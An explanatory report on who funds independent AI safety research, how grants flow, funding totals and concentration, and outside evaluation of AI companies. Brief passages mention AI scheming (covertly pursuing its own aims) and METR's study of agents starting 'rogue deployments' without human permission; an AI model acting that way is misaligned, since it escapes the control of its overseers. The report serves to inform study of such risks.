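# Philanthropic Funding of Independent AI Safety Research

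## Who pays for AI safety research, and how the practice began

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Some of it is technical work on how the systems behave, such as testing whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack. Other work examines how companies and governments should control the systems, including what a law on AI should require. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an early survey of the subject for donors, highlights two kinds of harm. People may use a powerful system as a weapon or as a tool of social control, or a system may pursue a badly specified goal so effectively that people lose control of it.

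Frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models, do a good deal of AI safety research themselves. A few wealthy donors pay for much of the research done elsewhere. Among the most prominent are Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna; and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy.

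### Where the research happens

Frontier companies pay their own safety staff out of revenue and investors' money. University researchers draw on a wider mix of private donors, governments and companies. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of funders, includes AI Forge, a programme through which two US government agencies pay American universities to study how to interpret and control AI systems. In 2026 Google DeepMind joined Schmidt Sciences, the Schmidts' research charity, in a funding call for research on the safety of many AI systems acting together.

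Some governments also have their own institutes. The British government pays the staff of its AI Security Institute, which tests new models. The institute's Alignment Project is a pooled research fund whose backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Nonprofit research groups, such as the model-testing organisation METR, receive no tuition fees or taxes and depend heavily on donations.

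Independent research here means work by people whom no frontier company employs, though a frontier company may still help fund it. For example, part of a university scientist's Alignment Project grant may come from Anthropic or OpenAI. According to Manifund, the project's backers have not published how much each contributed, so outsiders cannot work out the companies' share. Researchers and programmes can also have ties to these companies other than funding. Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) lists 27 projects, including one from Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University researcher who was also on OpenAI's board. OpenAI also gave the programme access to its models.

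Funders differ in how strictly they treat such ties. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from donors in several countries, refuses gifts from major AI companies and their employees. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that plans large grants for safety work, owns a large stake in OpenAI. A researcher it funds could work outside the AI companies and still rely on a funder whose wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's value.

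### Three groups of donors

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who made his money from Skype, the internet calling service, and then invested in technology start-ups, including Anthropic. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, judged that Tallinn had arguably done more about the danger from AI than any other technology investor, including the far better-known Elon Musk. Tallinn's interview on the podcast Manifold opens with an argument about an AI that no longer needs humans because it can build its own infrastructure and improve itself. In a December 2026 interview, he said he expected human extinction "in a few years" if governments did not regulate AI, according to International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026). Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) reported from the same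 interview that he wants to halt the training of new models but let people keep using existing ones. Much of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme with no endowment. In 2020 he also made a five-year pledge that tied his giving to the price of the cryptocurrency ether. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, he put his commitment for 2024 at 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year.

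Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. He and Cari Tuna give through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff. A separate organisation, Coefficient Giving, investigates causes and recommends grants. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and its communications director says in *The story behind our new name* that for most of its history it worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Coefficient Giving (2025) said it changed its name because of its growing work for other donors. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna argued for funding AI safety on the grounds that companies have very strong commercial reasons to make AI more capable and no comparable reasons to make sure people deploy it safely. She said her heart had been in global health for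 most of her time as a donor, and that she came to feel the urgency of AI safety only as she watched the technology improve year after year.

Eric and Wendy Schmidt's wealth comes largely from shares in Google, where he was chief executive from 2001 to 2011. In 2024 they founded Schmidt Sciences, which supports research in fields from astrophysics to climate. Eric Schmidt has described the danger as AI systems that "act in ways that contradict human values and interests", and he called that risk avoidable. His worry is milder than Tallinn's, and the couple's giving reflects this. Manifund describes the wider AI programme at Schmidt Sciences as more concerned with beneficial uses of AI, and with speeding up its capabilities, than with safety.

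### The route of one grant

A grant usually involves a donor who supplies the money, a grantmaker who chooses where it goes, and a legal entity that receives it. The grantmaker may also be the donor, and the recipient often holds the money for a project that is not a legal entity itself.

AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers to the field try out research projects in teams, applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) for its 2026 round. SFF calls itself a "virtual fund" because it collects applications and organises their evaluation, and donors then use its recommendations to decide what to give. Part-time evaluators judged the camp's application by a method called the S-Process. SFF's grant list shows $90,000 for the camp from Tallinn and $137,000 from Moskovitz, who joined Tallinn as a funder that year. Tallinn also pledged a further $28,000 in matching funds, which the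 camp gets only if it raises money elsewhere.

These sums go to Ashgro, Inc., a charity that acts as the camp's fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is a registered organisation that accepts money for a project, keeps the accounts and takes legal responsibility for the spending. Without one, a small group would have to set up its own charity before many donors could pay it. Projects can change sponsors, and in 2021 the camp's money went to Rethink Charity instead. In the 2026 round, Ashgro also received grants for four other projects, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, itself a research group, received money for two projects outside its own general budget. Adding up grants by payee therefore gives a misleading picture of who does the work.

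The purpose of the grant is "general support of AI Safety Camp". General support is money that the recipient may spend on anything within its mission, from salaries to rent. Because this grant supports the camp's mission, Ashgro may not move the money to another project. In the same round, METR received general support for the whole organisation. Apollo Research, a company with a public-benefit charter, received general support only for its work on AI governance and on scheming, in which AI systems covertly pursue their own aims.

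A project grant is narrower still. The donor pays for a particular piece of research, usually with a budget and an end date, and the researcher cannot simply switch to a better idea. Universities are familiar with this kind of grant, which often limits overhead, the share the university keeps for buildings and administration.

An SFF recommendation does not guarantee payment. In October 2026, SFF withdrew one it had already announced, because of the recipient's public statements, and the donors did not pay the remainder, according to Manifund.

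Some funding passes through more than one grantmaker. Coefficient Giving made a three-year general support grant to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own small grants to people starting work on AI safety. Giving someone else a budget for making grants is called regranting, and the same dollar can then appear in the accounts of both grantmakers.

### From a $5,000 cheque to the Future of Life Institute

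Tallinn, who had sold his Skype shares after eBay bought the company in 2005, began giving after reading the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who predicted that machines cleverer than people would end human civilisation. He came across one of Yudkowsky's essays online in 2007, wrote a program to collect everything Yudkowsky had published online, more than 1,000 pieces, and spent most of a year reading them. *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a 2018 profile in Popular Science, reports that the two then met for four hours in California, after which Tallinn wrote a $5,000 cheque to Yudkowsky's employer, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. By the time of the profile, Tallinn had given it more than $600,000 and was supporting 11 organisations with different approaches, in the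 hope that one of them would work.

Tallinn also helped to create new institutes. The University of Cambridge's *Light cycles* (2012) reported on 25 November 2012 that he, the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees had proposed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, to study technologies that might cause human extinction. Price told the university that Tallinn, when pessimistic, rated an accident with AI as a likelier cause of his own death than cancer or heart disease. Price was intrigued to hear this from someone so firmly rooted in the industry.

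The announcement came before the centre had premises or long-term funding. Nine months later, its acting manager wrote in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk* that a seed donation from Tallinn was covering lectures, workshops and staff time for grant applications. Popular Science put his initial contribution at nearly $200,000. Part of the donation therefore paid staff to seek larger sums, including a five-year grant from the European Research Council.

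In 2014 Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer group in Boston with the physicist Max Tegmark as president. In January 2015 FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The founders of DeepMind and research leaders from Facebook and Microsoft signed it. Elon Musk, already an adviser to CSER, then gave $10 million for a research programme managed by FLI. CSER (2015) announced the gift on 15 January.

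### The 2015 grants and Open Philanthropy's entry

FLI spent the first part of Musk's money through a request for proposals, in which a funder publishes the research questions it will pay for and invites applications. It received about 300 applications for nearly $100 million in total, according to GiveWell. On 1 July 2015 FLI chose 37 teams to share about $7 million, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). The projects ranged from systems that learn human preferences by watching people's behaviour to a study of how to keep autonomous weapons under human control. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's CSER were to share one award of £1 million, according to *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (University of Oxford, 2015).

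Musk had capped his contribution to this call at $6 million. Open Philanthropy had named risks from AI as a priority in March 2015 and followed the call closely from its start. It concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals without money, so it contributed the remaining $1,186,000. Its reviewers included Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and now chief executive of Anthropic.

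Open Philanthropy's additional grant also made it easier for FLI to accept projects that lasted only one or two years. Musk's terms required FLI to pay out $2 million in each of three years, so these shorter projects would otherwise have left part of the later instalments unspent.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the benefits of its funding were uncertain. It thought the added projects were very unlikely to have received money from this call otherwise, but that some were fairly likely to have found it elsewhere. It saw the greatest risk as the research not helping. It also hoped to give a good first experience to academics who had never applied for money in this field. The field was then tiny. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each ran on roughly $1 million a year, so this single call had committed several times the annual budget of either.

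At that time Open Philanthropy was still a joint project of GiveWell, which researches charities for donors, and Good Ventures. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences

Tallinn, meanwhile, had been making grants through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that the mathematician Andrew Critch co-founded. In 2019 the nonprofit passed on about $2 million of Tallinn's donations to start SFF, which Critch set up with Tallinn's support. The money for that year's grants was held in a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity whose holder recommends which organisations the charity should pay.

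SFF lists 20 grants from its two rounds in 2019, totaling $1.8 million. Two of the first six went to institutes Tallinn had helped found, FLI ($130,000) and CSER ($40,000). The largest grant of the second round, $160,000, went to the Longevity Research Institute, so even at the start SFF's total included money for work other than AI safety. From 2020 on, SFF usually lists Tallinn as the source of the money. A second donor, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, funded some of the grants in 2020 and 2021.

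Schmidt Sciences, the Schmidts' charity, announced its first AI safety grants on 11 February 2025, with $10 million for 27 projects on how to test and evaluate large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Like FLI ten years earlier, it funded particular projects, and it chose researchers who disagree about the technology. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who has warned that it could be catastrophic, and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI. Michael Belinsky, who led the programme, said at its launch that philanthropy, companies and governments were all spending too little on AI safety. He left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026.

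## Finding out how much is given and by whom

Estimates of the field's funding start with the grants that funders publish. Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Schmidt Sciences each keep a public list. American charities also report their grants to the IRS every year, and some recipients announce what they have received. Anyone compiling an estimate has to choose a year, decide which grants count as AI safety, remove duplicates and guess how much was given by funders who publish nothing.

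Manifund, a platform where people make grants in public, has compiled the figures in two ways. Its Trace database, launched in August 2026, collects records of individual grants from more than twenty sources, including tax filings and recipients' announcements. AI assigns most of the cause labels, and Manifund warns that some may be wrong. By November, Trace listed more than 4,900 grants totaling $3.5 billion, the earliest from 2007. Manifund's funder bulletin gives yearly totals, so it is the better starting point for finding out who funds the field now.

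### Totals for 2025 and 2026

The bulletin's main table covers thirteen grantmakers, including several not yet mentioned in this report. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds, and Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) makes fast grants with money from several donors. Lightcone Commons, announced in July 2026, pools donors' money and uses a selection method similar to SFF's. The GTR AI Safety Fund is spending money pledged by the German investor Jan Beckers, and the Transformative AI Fund replaced the older Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026.

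These are Manifund's figures as of 1 November 2026, with the basis for each:

| Grantmaker | 2025 | Basis | Expected 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | Published grant lists | $1bn | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | No AI safety grants yet | $250m | Guess |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | Staff member's post | $200m | Target on a hiring page no longer online |
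| Macroscopic | $30m | Effective Altruism Forum page | $100m | Its own plan ("up to") |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | | $100m | Target in a job posting |
| SFF | $35m | Published | $64m | Published, main round only |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | Not yet running | $45m | Its own forecast for one round |
| AISTOF | $15m | Guess | $40m | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | Published | $20m | Guess |
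| BlueDot Impact | $0 | Under $10,000 in grants | $11m | Projection from published grants |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | | $10m | Guess from a multi-year pledge |
| Manifund | $6m | Published | $8m | Projection from published grants |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | Published | $4m | Guess from money left over |
| **Total** | **$566m** | | **$1,852m** | |

The 2025 column is fairly solid. Published grants account for about $461 million of the $566 million, and most of the rest is Longview's.

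The 2026 column is much less reliable. Only the rows for SFF, BlueDot and Manifund, which total $83 million, start from a count of that year's grants. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is a guess based on its June statement that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that also covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people. By November it had not published a list of those grants. Longview took down the page with its $200 million target and has since said only that it expects 2026 to be "substantially bigger" than 2025. For AISTOF in 2026, Manifund projects $40 million in the bulletin but lists $25 million in Trace.

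### How concentrated the giving is

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each funder's percentage share of the total. The index is 10,000 with a single funder, 5,000 with two equal funders, and 1,000 with ten. Squaring the shares makes the largest funder count for far more than the small ones.

In 2025 Coefficient accounted for 72.2% of the money from the eight grantmakers with figures above zero. Squaring each grantmaker's percentage share and adding the results gives a concentration index of about 5,400, slightly above the 5,000 for a field with two equal funders. Coefficient contributes about 5,213 of that total, Longview (10.6%) 112, SFF (6.2%) 38, and the other five about 39 between them.

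In the 2026 figures, Coefficient's share falls to 54%, which adds 2,916 (54 squared) to the concentration index. The OpenAI Foundation adds 182, Longview 117 and the other ten funders about 83. The total is about 3,300, nearly the same as if three funders gave equal amounts.

That fall depends heavily on the two least well-supported large figures in the table. Without the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, Coefficient's share would be 62% and the index about 4,160. If Longview also gave no more than the $60 million it gave in 2025, the share would be 68% and the index about 4,830, not far below the previous year's. Coefficient's dominance is well established for both years, but the case that the field is becoming less concentrated rests mostly on money that other funders have not yet shown they gave.

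### Counting donors instead of grantmakers

The table lists the organisations that distribute the money, and one donor can fund several of them. Dustin Moskovitz's fortune supplies most of Coefficient's money, and he also provided $29.03 million of SFF's 2026 main round, to which Jaan Tallinn gave $34.10 million. A tentative list of funders for Lightcone Commons' first round included about $5 million from Moskovitz.

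Coefficient's $1 billion can go in the same column. Coefficient expected to make around $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 with money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and further grants with money from other donors, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for its AI teams. Combining these sums gives about $1.03 billion, or 56% of the 2026 total, and raises the index from about 3,300 to about 3,500.

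This change is small for the field as a whole, but it matters more to a research group that wants a second source of income. In 2025 Tallinn funded SFF's round, so a group with grants from both SFF and Coefficient had two separate donors. In 2026 Moskovitz supplied 46% of SFF's main round, so a group could receive grants from both organisations and still depend largely on him.

Grouping grants by donor rather than by grantmaker can also lower the measured concentration. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports over $1 billion in giving across all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. The letter does not break down that $200 million by cause. If AI safety's share of it matched AI safety's share of Coefficient's total giving, Good Ventures supplied about 58% of the field's 2025 funding. If all of it went to AI safety, which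 is unlikely, Good Ventures supplied about 37%. The 72% calculated earlier is therefore Coefficient's share as a grantmaker, and the couple's own share was probably lower.

The bulletin lacks the figures needed for a full table by donor. It gives one total each for Longview, Astralis and AISTOF, all of which handle money from several donors.

### Money that appears twice

Because of regranting, the same money can appear in two rows of the table. Coefficient granted BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years in 2025, and BlueDot now has its own row. By November, AISTOF had made $2.77 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund, so that money can be counted in both rows. The Long-Term Future Fund had about $2.8 million left for existing applicants when it closed, and planned to spend most of it through Lightcone Commons' first round.

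Even if all of BlueDot's expected $11 million came from Coefficient, these repeats would add up to less than $17 million, or under 1% of the 2026 total. Manifund also judges that repeats make little difference overall.

Double counting can badly distort the figure for a single funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announced a round of $21.29 million that included $9.62 million recommended by another programme, Lightspeed Grants, because Jaan Tallinn had asked for a joint announcement. Anyone who added a separate Lightspeed total to SFF's would have counted that $9.62 million twice.

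### Grants that do not belong, and grants that are missing

Coefficient gives so much that errors in its figure matter more than errors in any other funder's. Manifund reached $409 million by adding two of Coefficient's public lists: $324.3 million from its Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85.0 million from a fund for other work on global catastrophic risks. According to Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, the second fund supports work that spans AI and biological risks, as well as the effective altruism movement, a community that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Part of the $85 million is therefore not for AI safety.

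The public lists also leave grants out. According to the chief executive's letter, Coefficient Giving's technical safety team alone made more than 200 grants in 2025, but the public list shows 189 for the entire AI fund. The dollar totals also differ. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $351 million as Coefficient Giving's 2025 commitments for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting the organisations they work in). The list shows $324.3 million for the whole AI fund, which is less even though the description of the $351 million does not mention AI policy. This difference is weaker evidence than the number of grants, because some of the fieldbuilding may belong to the other fund.

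The omissions for 2026 are much larger. According to Manifund, the public database lacked three grants that Coefficient had announced: $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation; more than $70 million for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrusted AI systems under control; and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. These total about $240 million, as much as the database showed for the AI fund for the year so far. Dates and categories in the database also change. The 2025 total for the catastrophic risks fund fell from $97 million to $85 million over two weeks in September 2026.

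None of this overturns the finding for 2025. With $351 million instead of $409 million, Coefficient's share is 69% and the index is about 5,000. With only the $324.3 million, the share is 67% and the index is about 4,800.

A more serious mistake is to take a total for all causes as the total for AI safety. Coefficient's $1 billion for 2025 includes global health and farm animal welfare, and using it for AI safety would more than double the true figure. For 2026, the bulletin describes Coefficient's $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks, which would include biosecurity. But Coefficient Giving said in September that its AI commitments alone were on course to pass $1 billion, and it counted more than $150 million for biosecurity separately. If that is right, the bulletin's figure is not too high for AI. Coefficient's giving for all causes was heading for $2 billion, according to Smith (2026),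 in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

SFF's total also includes money for causes other than AI, though on a smaller scale. Its 2025 grants include $1.5 million for SecureDNA, a biosecurity project. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an independent breakdown based on the recipients' websites, put 86% of the money in AI and 7% in biosecurity. By that estimate, about $30 million went to AI.

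### Promises and payments

Funders often announce a grant years before they have paid all of it. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is the base grant and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. The base includes a small budget for regranting, so some of the money may later also appear in other groups' accounts.

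Coefficient reports how much it commits each year, but some grants cover several years. Redwood's $70 million covers two years, and a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, covers three. Together the grants total $138 million, but spread evenly they provide about $58 million a year. Coefficient's reported total therefore overstates what researchers can spend in a year of large new commitments, and would understate it in a later year with few new ones.

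The Survival and Flourishing Fund's totals also include conditional money. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports $34.33 million in recommendations, including $9.71 million in matching pledges that depended on gifts from other donors. For FAR AI, a research nonprofit, $719,000 of the $919,000 recommended was a matching pledge.

The gap is even wider for the OpenAI Foundation. By late September 2026 it had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to figures Manifund takes from the news site Inside Philanthropy. The bulletin's figure for AI safety alone, $250 million, is more than that total payout.

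### A critic's count

Critics of the field also add up its funding. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who researches technology culture, has spent years mapping the groups that warn about AI catastrophe. Fortune (2025) reported that she estimated a small circle of donors had given more than $1 billion, and that David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, used her research to argue that public distrust of AI is manufactured. The donors she counted include Moskovitz and Tallinn, along with Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

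The figure is plausible as a total over many years and may be low, since Coefficient's stated commitments for 2024 and 2025 alone come to $519 million. But the figure is not comparable with the bulletin's $566 million, which covers a single year.

The two counts also cover different work. Weiss-Blatt's map includes hundreds of groups that campaign for strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI, so part of the $1 billion paid for advocacy. Counting advocacy is reasonable when studying political influence, but the resulting total overstates funding for research.

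A map of this funding counts regranted money more than once if it adds up what each group received. Adding up what each original donor gave avoids this. A list of Bankman-Fried's announced grants also does not show which ones had been paid when FTX collapsed in November 2022.

### Governments and companies

Outside philanthropy, the available figures mostly describe single programmes. The British government's Alignment Project has more than £27 million, but some of that came from Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF, so adding it to the table would count some donations twice. AI Forge, the American government programme for university research, offers one-year awards of about $1.5 million each, but that is not the programme's total budget.

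Companies have made some specific commitments to outside researchers. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised computing power, which it valued at $250 million over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, more than SFF's total for 2025, but computing time cannot be used to pay salaries. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to train AI systems, has committed $5 million, partly in those experts' time. A fund run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, began in 2023 with just over $10 million and had distributed most of it by the end of 2025.

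These sums do not show what any government or company spends on AI safety in a year, because they leave out the pay and computing that frontier companies provide for their own safety teams and the running costs of the British AI Security Institute. Coefficient's 72% is therefore its share of what eight grantmakers gave in 2025. If companies and governments together spent as much on safety as those eight did, Coefficient's share of all spending would be 36%.

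## Deciding whether to fund research outside the AI companies

Safety researchers at frontier AI companies have unreleased models to study, a great deal of computing power and pay that charities cannot match. Nonprofit researchers have less of all three, so a donor needs a reason to think they will do something the companies will not. The reasons vary by organisation. A group that checks companies' safety claims has to be free of their influence, while a group that works on mathematical theory may mainly need good people and time.

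### Companies have a stake in the results

A company that tests its own model stands to lose from a bad result. It may have to delay a release, pay for stronger safeguards or explain itself to a regulator. Its researchers can be honest and still design a lenient test, or stop looking once they have a reassuring answer.

Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models offer some evidence of this. The model-testing nonprofit METR (2026) reviewed the February 2026 report, which relied partly on a survey about use of the company's model, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. One of its criticisms was that the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions made the results weak evidence about the overall risk.

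Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

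Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate, so it was not false. But readers could not tell from it whether the estimate was close to two or far below, and the difference affects how they interpret the company's safety position. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

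Outside evaluators have interests too, above all in keeping the companies' cooperation. In February and March 2026, METR examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start small ones but could not make them hard to shut down. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its choices. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question.

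Donors can exert pressure in the opposite direction. If a nonprofit's funders fear that AI will end humanity, an alarming result may help it raise money. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, which is some evidence against a bias toward alarming results at METR, but little evidence about other groups.

AI companies' self-interest is a reason to fund a second opinion from someone with different incentives. This reason is strongest when a company has made a specific claim that an outsider can check.

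### Publishing what a company would keep private

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, shows that an outsider can learn a lot about an AI company, though little of it may reach the public. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company examining how far AI was speeding up its research. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to Brinsa, they did not ask to try the unreleased models.

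Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Part of the evidence is public. Anthropic combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, using its own version of an index designed by Epoch AI. METR estimated that since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and an analysis that included every developer's models gave 1.4. From these figures alone, a reader could reasonably believe that Anthropic had barely sped up or that its pace had nearly tripled.

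METR had other evidence for settling on a figure near two, but it reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The company's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how one developer became faster would also help its rivals, but outsiders cannot judge whether every redaction was necessary.

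Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also cancelled one part of the assessment midway, a check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so it had no finding to describe, whereas it could at least describe what the redacted evidence was about.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, but METR still gave the public an outside estimate of the pace and an account of where it disagreed with the company. AP (2026) reported the estimate the same day and called METR "an independent monitoring group".

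How much a nonprofit can publish depends on the terms of each project, and METR's terms varied a good deal during 2026:

- For the study of rogue deployments, any company could withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its private information. No company had the right to approve the final report.
- For a review published on 20 October, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal risk report.
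- For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that it had done so, and whether a finding depended on the missing material.
- Under an arrangement announced on 15 October, six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. According to Sizov (2026), in *Anthropic Allows Independent Researchers to Look "Under the Hood" with Employee-Level Access*, a Ukrainian news report, Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

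The last of these is clearly the best for readers, but Anthropic grants it voluntarily. The company compared the arrangement to regulators placing inspectors inside large banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because a bank cannot send its inspectors away and Anthropic can. METR itself has noted that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. In an earlier post, METR wrote that it had not intended to claim to have audited any company or to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability".

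Access also does not replace tests that others can repeat. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, made this point about the October arrangement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Another research group can rerun a published test on a released model, but it cannot repeat METR's review of documents that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

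Donors can pay an evaluator's salaries so that it does not need fees from the companies it evaluates. They can also fund work on released models that requires no one's permission, but they cannot force a company to open its records.

### Work that earns no revenue

Companies have a commercial reason to fund some safety research, because customers want an assistant that follows instructions and does not embarrass them. Fewer customers would pay for a result showing that a popular safety method cannot work, or for a warning system that helps a company's rivals as much as the company. METR (2025), for example, planned to develop better ways of predicting capabilities that could lead to people losing control of AI. Everyone would benefit from such warnings, so no single buyer has much reason to pay for them.

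The research nonprofit Resolution is a larger bet on this kind of work. It studies alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and seeks methods based on theory as well as experiments. It hopes either to make progress or to learn why the problem is hard. Resolution was formerly called Sequent but is unrelated to the London code-verification start-up Sequent, backed by Jaan Tallinn.

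The usual objection to funding research outside the AI companies is that nonprofits cannot do it well, because the companies have the computing power and can outbid them for staff. Coefficient Giving is trying to remove that obstacle with a $160 million grant to Resolution, which is more than a quarter of what all the grantmakers in Manifund's table gave in 2025. The $108 million base lets Resolution begin hiring and buying computing power. The other $52 million is conditional, so Coefficient does not have to pay the full amount if Resolution cannot find the staff it needs.

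The money only partly closes the gap with the AI companies. Resolution says its pay is well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer but will not match the shares that frontier companies give their staff. It plans to run small and medium-sized experiments, but no large training runs. It also wants to use AI systems for part of the theoretical work, so some of the grant will probably go to the companies that sell access to those systems.

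Resolution has yet to show whether this much money produces better research. The grant shows that a nonprofit can now raise a large sum quickly, because it was confirmed six weeks after Resolution's first conversation with Coefficient. Resolution has only one funder for now, though it hopes to add others once it has results.

FAR.AI, founded in 2022, has grown with money from several sources. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces funding commitments made during 2025 and a plan to expand from 15 researchers to more than 30 over the following year. The money also supports research on governance, workshops and a programme for at least 20 fellows a year. The main funders are Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, and the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier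 Model Forum supports.

FAR.AI argues that having several funders protects its independence and would help it survive the loss of one. That depends on how much each funder gives, which is not in the announcement. SFF's 2025 recommendation, most of it a matching pledge, came to about 3% of the $30 million, so losing SFF's money would matter far less than losing a funder that supplied half the budget. FAR.AI has more sources of money than Resolution, but some of its funding is company-backed, because the AI Safety Fund is linked to industry through the Frontier Model Forum.

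Even a well-funded nonprofit may lose its researchers to the companies. While METR was assessing Anthropic, it disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job there, received an offer and declined it. METR sensibly had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work, but the episode shows that an evaluator's staff can be job candidates at the company they evaluate.

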